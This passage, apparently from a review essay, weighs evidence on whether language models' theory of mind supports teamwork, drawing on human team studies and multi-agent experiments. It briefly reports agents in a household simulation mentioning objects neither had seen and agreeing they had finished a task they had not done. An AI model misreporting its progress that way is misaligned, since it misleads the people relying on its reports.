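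GPT-5 succeeded at 80% of the action tasks and 77% of the question sets, which suggests that the two versions were about equally hard. But its answers predicted its actions poorly. It created the right beliefs in 82% of the cases where it had answered every question correctly, and in 73% of the cases where it had not. The link was stronger for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which created the right beliefs in 52% and 31% of those cases, respectively.

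Some of this mismatch may be due to chance. A model can answer the same question differently each time it is asked, and two noisy tests of the same ability will also disagree. Running each version several times would show how consistent a model's results are on that version, which limits how closely they could agree with the results of any other test.

No published study appears to have made such a comparison with CReST. Researchers could start by asking the same models, at selected turns in the same transcripts, "Where does the director think the box is?" and comparing the answers with the traces. They could then retell the same events as short stories, to separate the effect of the dialogue from that of the form of the test. As a control, models could record what the director's map shows and what the rooms contain, without mentioning anyone's beliefs. Errors that also appear in the control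 would not be specific to reasoning about beliefs.

The model o3-mini seems to be the only one with published scores on both FANToM and CReST. It passed at most 1.9% of the FANToM sets but had one of the two best average scores on CReST. However, o3-mini judged its own traces, which makes the contrast less striking.

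## Whether tracking partners' beliefs goes with better teamwork

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz assume that a team's success often depends on what its members have understood as well as what they have said. If they are right, teams whose members hold matching beliefs should perform better, and so should teams with a member who is good at working out what a partner believes. The CReST scores can't confirm either point, because the models only read about pairs who had finished their search years before. Most evidence on matching beliefs comes from human teams, while recent studies of language models working together provide evidence on whether a perceptive partner helps.

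### Similar mental models and performance

The classic study is *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (2000), by John Mathieu and colleagues. They had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a flight-combat simulation. Each student separately completed a set of paired comparisons, and the researchers calculated how closely the partners' answers matched. Pairs with more similar mental models of either the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Mathieu and colleagues found that better teamwork accounted for the whole link between similarity and performance.

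The link is less clear among working professionals. Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger (2005), in *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models*, compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither of the two kinds of shared mental model they measured had a significant linear relationship with safety or efficiency, but together they predicted both, because the effect of one kind depended on the other.

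DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), who combined the results of earlier studies, describe similar thinking among teammates as a consistent foundation of team success, but call measuring it a persistent problem for this research. Teammates can also share a mental model that is wrong. The CReST pair who both wanted yellow boxes had the same goal, but it earned them no points on that part of the task. Lim and Klein (2006) observed that few studies had examined whether a team's mental models have to be accurate to be useful.

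A questionnaire gives one overall score for how similar two people's mental models are, while a turn-by-turn record could also show which of their beliefs diverged and when.

### A spotter and a photographer

Kowalyshyn and Scheutz tried to produce such a record in *Are you with me?*, presented at the 2026 CogSci conference. They had 20 pairs play a video game in which both players stood on the same tower. One player, the spotter, had written descriptions of the targets but could not see far. The other, the photographer, had powerful binoculars and relied on the spotter to say what to look for. Each pair played four eight-minute levels, and fog or white noise made each level harder after about five and a half minutes.

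A language model transcribed the conversations, and people checked the transcripts. Another model then updated a record of each player's beliefs, goals and commitments and listed the discrepancies. The discrepancies have the same four names as in the CReST study, but most are mismatches between the two partners rather than between a trace and an answer key.

The model found 1,447 discrepancies, or about 72 per pair, ranging from 44 to 176. Most were omissions, in which one player's mental model lacks something that is in the other's. The game makes omissions likely, since only the spotter had the descriptions. Some may be harmless, because a photographer doesn't need to know everything the spotter has read.

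Kowalyshyn and Scheutz used each pair's average discrepancy count on the first three levels to predict its count on the last level. A pair with 20, 14 and 17 discrepancies would have a predicted count of 17. The correlation between predicted and actual counts was 0.56 (*p* = 0.01). With only 20 pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.80.

This is a correlation between earlier and later discrepancies, not between discrepancies and performance. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz also warn that it may only reflect stable differences between teams. Suppose one pair has about ten discrepancies on every level and another has about 30. Their averages on the earlier levels will predict the last level well, even if nothing on those levels affected it. One pair may have more discrepancies because it talks more, which gives the model more statements to compare, and the study used total counts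 without adjusting for this. The model could also misread one player's way of speaking on all four levels. Testing whether each pair does worse when it has more discrepancies than it usually does would avoid these problems.

### Two teams are not enough

To validate the model's findings, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared the performance of two teams:

| Target | Maximum points | Team 8 | Team 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
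| Field with kangaroos and a poacher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Helipad with a helicopter and a person in a suit | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Water tower with a white cargo vehicle | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 19 | 8 | 5 |

The model had found more discrepancies for Team 16. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz write that the difference in performance "strongly correlate[s]" with this assessment, but they compare only two teams, and any two points lie on a straight line. Even if discrepancies had nothing to do with performance, the team with fewer of them would have performed better about half the time. The paper doesn't explain why they chose these two teams.

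A pair also had to talk to earn points. Only things the players explicitly confirmed seeing counted, so a quiet pair could find a target and score nothing. The same silence could lead the model to record omissions. The two measures might therefore agree because people who say what they see do better on both.

One of the examples is doubtful as well. Team 16's photographer said, "It's giving us different stuff," which Kowalyshyn and Scheutz count as a breakdown because both teams had received the same briefing. But the game did give the spotter and the photographer different information, so the photographer was right if "us" meant the two players.

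Kowalyshyn and Scheutz do not report checking the 1,447 discrepancies by hand. They say the model updates mental models as well as human annotators do, but when they checked one CReST dialogue by hand, they found many false reports. A sounder validation would check a sample of the discrepancies by hand and score all 20 pairs on all four levels, preferably from the photographs they took. With only 20 pairs, a correlation would still have to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so a modest link could easily go undetected.

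*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) cites several studies in which better theory of mind predicted better performance in human teams. It argues that the ability should also help people who work with language models, because they need an accurate idea of what the model knows and can do.

### Belief questions during a bomb hunt

*Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023) was one of the first studies to test models as team members. Three agents, each controlled by a language model, searched five rooms for five bombs. To defuse a bomb, the agents had to cut its coloured wires in the right order, and each agent had cutters for only two of the three colours. Each agent could see only the room it was in, but the agents could message one another.

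After each action, the researchers asked the agent whether a teammate knew about the result. Second-order questions asked whether a teammate was aware of what the agent itself knew. Human annotators who could see the whole game judged the answers. In some of the games, each agent also kept a written record of its beliefs and updated it every round:

| Team | Rounds taken (limit 30) | Valid actions | First-order questions right | Second-order questions right |
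|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Did not finish | 62.5% | 41.9% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4 | 28.3 | 71.8% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 with a belief record | 12.3 | 86.1% | 80.1% | 69.4% |

The record more than halved the time GPT-4 needed to dispose of the bombs and improved its answers about teammates. But it listed what the agent itself knew, such as the colours of a bomb's wires, not what its teammates believed. Without the record, the agents could remember only the rules and the previous two rounds. The record probably helped mainly as a memory aid, which would improve both bomb disposal and answers about teammates without either causing the other. Li, Chong and colleagues also ran only three games of each kind.

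Some questions had no simple answer. In one game, Alpha told the others it was going to Room 8, which it could not reach from where it was. One question was whether Charlie thought Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Charlie might have believed the message, or might have noticed Alpha's location and worked out that the move had failed. The annotators discussed such cases to keep their standards consistent, but Li, Chong and colleagues concede that the resulting answer key is only an approximation.

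### Describing a belief and acting on it

An agent can answer a question about a teammate's belief and then ignore the answer when it decides what to do. In 2024, Matthew Riemer and colleagues distinguished "literal" from "functional" theory of mind. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) describes the literal kind as predicting a partner's behaviour from a description, and the functional kind as adapting one's own behaviour to the partner.

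Suppose a model plays the searcher and reaches a corner where the director's map shows a blue box that does not exist. If it records that "the director believes there is a blue box here", it has described his belief correctly, which is all that a CReST trace tests. To act on this knowledge, it has to tell him that the box is missing before he plans the next move around it.

According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), models such as GPT-4 do very well on basic questions about mental states but often fail to use the same knowledge in their decisions. When instructions are vague, for example, coding agents rarely ask what the user meant and instead proceed confidently. The paper adds that people often fail in similar ways.

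In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) scored understanding and action separately. In their task, an agent helps a simulated person reach a gem on a grid with locked doors. In one scenario, the person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" A yellow door further on also blocks the way to the gem the person wants, so a helpful agent works out which gem that is and brings both keys.

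There were 20 scenarios, 12 of them with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The researchers also had 52 people play the agent in ten scenarios each. The models worked either with almost the same information as the people or with seven worked examples and extra rules, one of which told them to apply theory of mind:

| Agent | Inferred the right goal | Score for best actions | Whole plan correct |
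|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, same information as people | 50% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, examples and extra rules | 85% | 92.5% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1, same information as people | 60% | 73.5% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1, examples and extra rules | 80% | 73.5% | 70% |
| People | 80.4% | 86.2% | 71.2% |

With the extra help, DeepSeek-R1 inferred the right goal in four more scenarios, but its score for choosing the best actions stayed the same. Conversely, an agent that fetches the red key earns some credit for its actions even if it hasn't understood which gem the person wants.

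Saad and colleagues emphasise that the examples brought GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to about the human level. The fairer comparison is with the versions without examples, and people did much better than those. The goal score depends partly on route planning, since an agent must work out which doors are between the person and each gem. Saad and colleagues also cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which theory of mind improved understanding between a person and an agent but did not improve their team performance.

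### Less conflict but fewer completed tasks

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür studied what happens when two model-controlled agents can talk. A robot and a humanoid did household tasks in a simulated home, such as putting two toys together and then moving them to a shelf. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of what it had seen. Some pairs worked in silence, some could send a message instead of acting, and some could send messages freely while acting.

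These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. "Conflict" is how often the two agents chose the same action on the same object when they were both deciding what to do. The last column shows how much of what either agent had seen by the end, both had seen:

| Condition | Tasks completed | Conflict | Overlap in what they had seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 70.6% | 94.1% | 92% |
| Each message costs a turn | 52.9% | 1.5% | 67% |
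| Free messages | 41.2% | 22.4% | 65% |

When sending a message used up a turn, talking nearly eliminated conflict, but the pairs completed fewer tasks. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large showed the same pattern. The published completion rates are impossible with the reported sample of 80 tasks but would fit a sample of 51, so the comparison may rest on fewer tasks than reported.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame the content of the messages. About two-thirds of the things the agents mentioned were things neither had seen. In one case, the agents agreed that they had finished a task they had not done at all. A researcher who counted only conflicts would have concluded that dialogue made these agents much better partners.

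The silent pairs ended with the most similar knowledge of the house because each agent had explored it on its own. Their success fits Mathieu and colleagues' finding about similar mental models, although the agents had no common ground in Clark's sense because they had exchanged no messages.

Dongre and Hakkani-Tür also tested whether agents chose their words with the partner's knowledge in mind. Their measure is

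*BSM* = *p*(new to partner | mentioned) − *p*(new to partner | seen by sender)

*BSM* stands for "belief-sensitive messaging". Suppose the robot has seen ten objects, four of which the humanoid has not seen. If the robot mentions five objects and three are new to the humanoid, *BSM* is 3/5 − 4/10 = 0.2. A positive value means the robot favours things its partner doesn't know about.

The actual values were −0.085 when sending a message used up a turn and −0.232 when it did not. The agents may still have considered what their partners knew, because people also mention shared knowledge to check that they understand each other. Mentions of things that neither agent had seen also count, so an agent that makes things up gets a lower value however well it understands its partner. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may invent less.

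### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, used the same type of household task but did not let the agents talk. They tested three kinds of help in every combination. Agents in the same room could see what the partner was doing, or automatically pool their knowledge of where objects were. The researchers could also instruct an agent to predict its partner's next action before choosing its own. These are the success rates of the two strongest models on 1,000 tasks:

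| Information available | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini, with prediction | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the agent sees of objects | 80.4% | 76.0% | 82.3% | 75.2% |
| Pooled knowledge of objects | 79.9% | 75.8% | 82.2% | 75.6% |
| Partner's visible activity | 81.2% | 79.1% | 83.6% | 78.4% |
| Both | 81.1% | 78.6% | 82.4% | 80.0% |

Prediction lowered success in every row. When two Llama models are included, it lowered success in 15 of 16 comparisons. It also did so in all four additional comparisons in which the agents had complete knowledge of the house. Seeing the partner's activity was more useful, and reduced DeepSeek's unnecessary rearranging of objects from 38.2% to 28.1% of its actions.

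Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that agents relied too much on their predictions. If an agent wrongly expects its partner to fetch a cup, neither may fetch it. The predictions were often wrong. Even with complete knowledge of the house, the Llama models predicted the right type of next action less than half the time.

Other explanations are possible. The prompts that asked for a prediction were longer, and the models could write at most 250 tokens (words or parts of words) at each step, so predicting may have left less room for planning. Predicting on command also differs from thinking about a partner when there is a reason to. Without instructions to predict, the models that mentioned their partners more often also completed more tasks. When the researchers required predictions, the models mentioned their partners far more often, but success fell.

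A correct prediction may require very little insight. An agent that sees its partner walking towards the living room can predict that the partner will walk there. Szlatincsán and colleagues first accepted such answers, then recalculated the scores counting only the next action as correct. Accuracy in predicting the type of action fell by more than a third. DeepSeek's robot predicted less accurately than any other when it could neither see its partner's activity nor pool knowledge, although DeepSeek completed more tasks than any other model when it did not have to make predictions.

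They conclude that better coordination, frequent mentions of a partner and leniently scored predictions are not necessarily evidence that a model attributes mental states. The experiment can't show that the models lacked this ability either, because nobody asked them what their partners believed.

*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that higher-order reasoning about a partner doesn't always help, and examines whether partners need to reason to the same depth. This might matter when two people meet in a narrow corridor, for example. They pass if one steps aside and the other keeps walking, but they still block each other if each anticipates the other and both step to the same side of the corridor.

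### Bringing hidden disagreements into the open

Liu and colleagues got better results by giving agents a chance to resolve their differences. They used their multiple-choice method to look for hidden disagreements in teams of Qwen3-8B agents, and gave the agents another round of discussion if it found any. The tasks came from BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, and HiddenBench, in which each group member has only part of the information needed for a decision.

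| Method | BigCodeBench-Hard | HiddenBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 21.6% | 24.6% |
| Agents reconsider whether they disagree | 21.0% | 26.2% |
| Questions from untrained Qwen3-8B | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Questions from GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 33.8% |
| Questions from the trained 8B model | 25.0% | 35.4% |

The content of the agents' discussions mattered more to their improvement than the length. On HiddenBench, Liu and colleagues found that questions from the trained and untrained models led to extra discussion equally often, in 89.2% of cases, and added a similar number of rounds, at 1.74 and 1.57. But the trained model's questions raised the success rate by 10.8 points, compared with 3.1 points for the untrained model's.

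The trained model also helped stronger teams. GPT-5.4 agents gained 2.7 points on the programming problems and 7.6 on HiddenBench. But the Qwen3-8B teams' gains amount to about five more programming problems out of 148 and seven more HiddenBench tasks out of 65, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

These results are good evidence that hidden disagreements can hurt a team and that exposing them can help. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind because, as with the meetings, a model can write a useful question without knowing who believes what.

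### Task success as evidence of theory of mind

Task success is easier to measure than a trace score because counting the blocks in a box doesn't require inferring what a director meant by "okay." It also tests whether an agent can use what it knows about a partner, which matters more to a rescue team than whether the agent can write that knowledge down.

Agents can succeed without any theory of mind. In the bomb game, a planning program finished fastest, in six rounds. Because it controlled all three agents and shared information between them perfectly, it did not need to represent what any agent believed about another. An agent can also fail despite understanding its partner, for example because it plans badly or runs out of time.

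When people work with a model, better results also don't necessarily mean that the partners understand each other better. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had 40 people solve puzzles with GPT-4.1. One partner knew the target pattern and told the other where to put the pieces. The pairs solved significantly more puzzles when the partner giving instructions could see the other's work. But they did not improve over four puzzles, even though the same pieces kept appearing, so there was no sign that they were learning to understand each other. Poelitz and colleagues also point out that a model may use the same words as its partner without the two having any real common ground.

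A better test would change what the partner believes while keeping everything else the same. Suppose that a model plays the searcher in CReST, has a copy of the director's map and reaches an empty corner. Researchers could compare three versions:

| Version | Director's map | What the director believes | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows a box in the corner | There is a box | Tell him that it is missing |
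| 2 | Shows no box | There is no box | No warning needed |
| 3 | Shows a box in the corner | There is no box, because he has learned that the map is wrong | No warning needed |

A model that acts on the director's belief would warn him only in version 1, while one that only compares the map with the room would give the same warning in versions 1 and 3. Researchers could also have the model write a trace at the same moment, to see whether it warns him more reliably when it has recorded his belief correctly. No published study appears to have compared CReST traces with a model's behaviour as a team member in this way.
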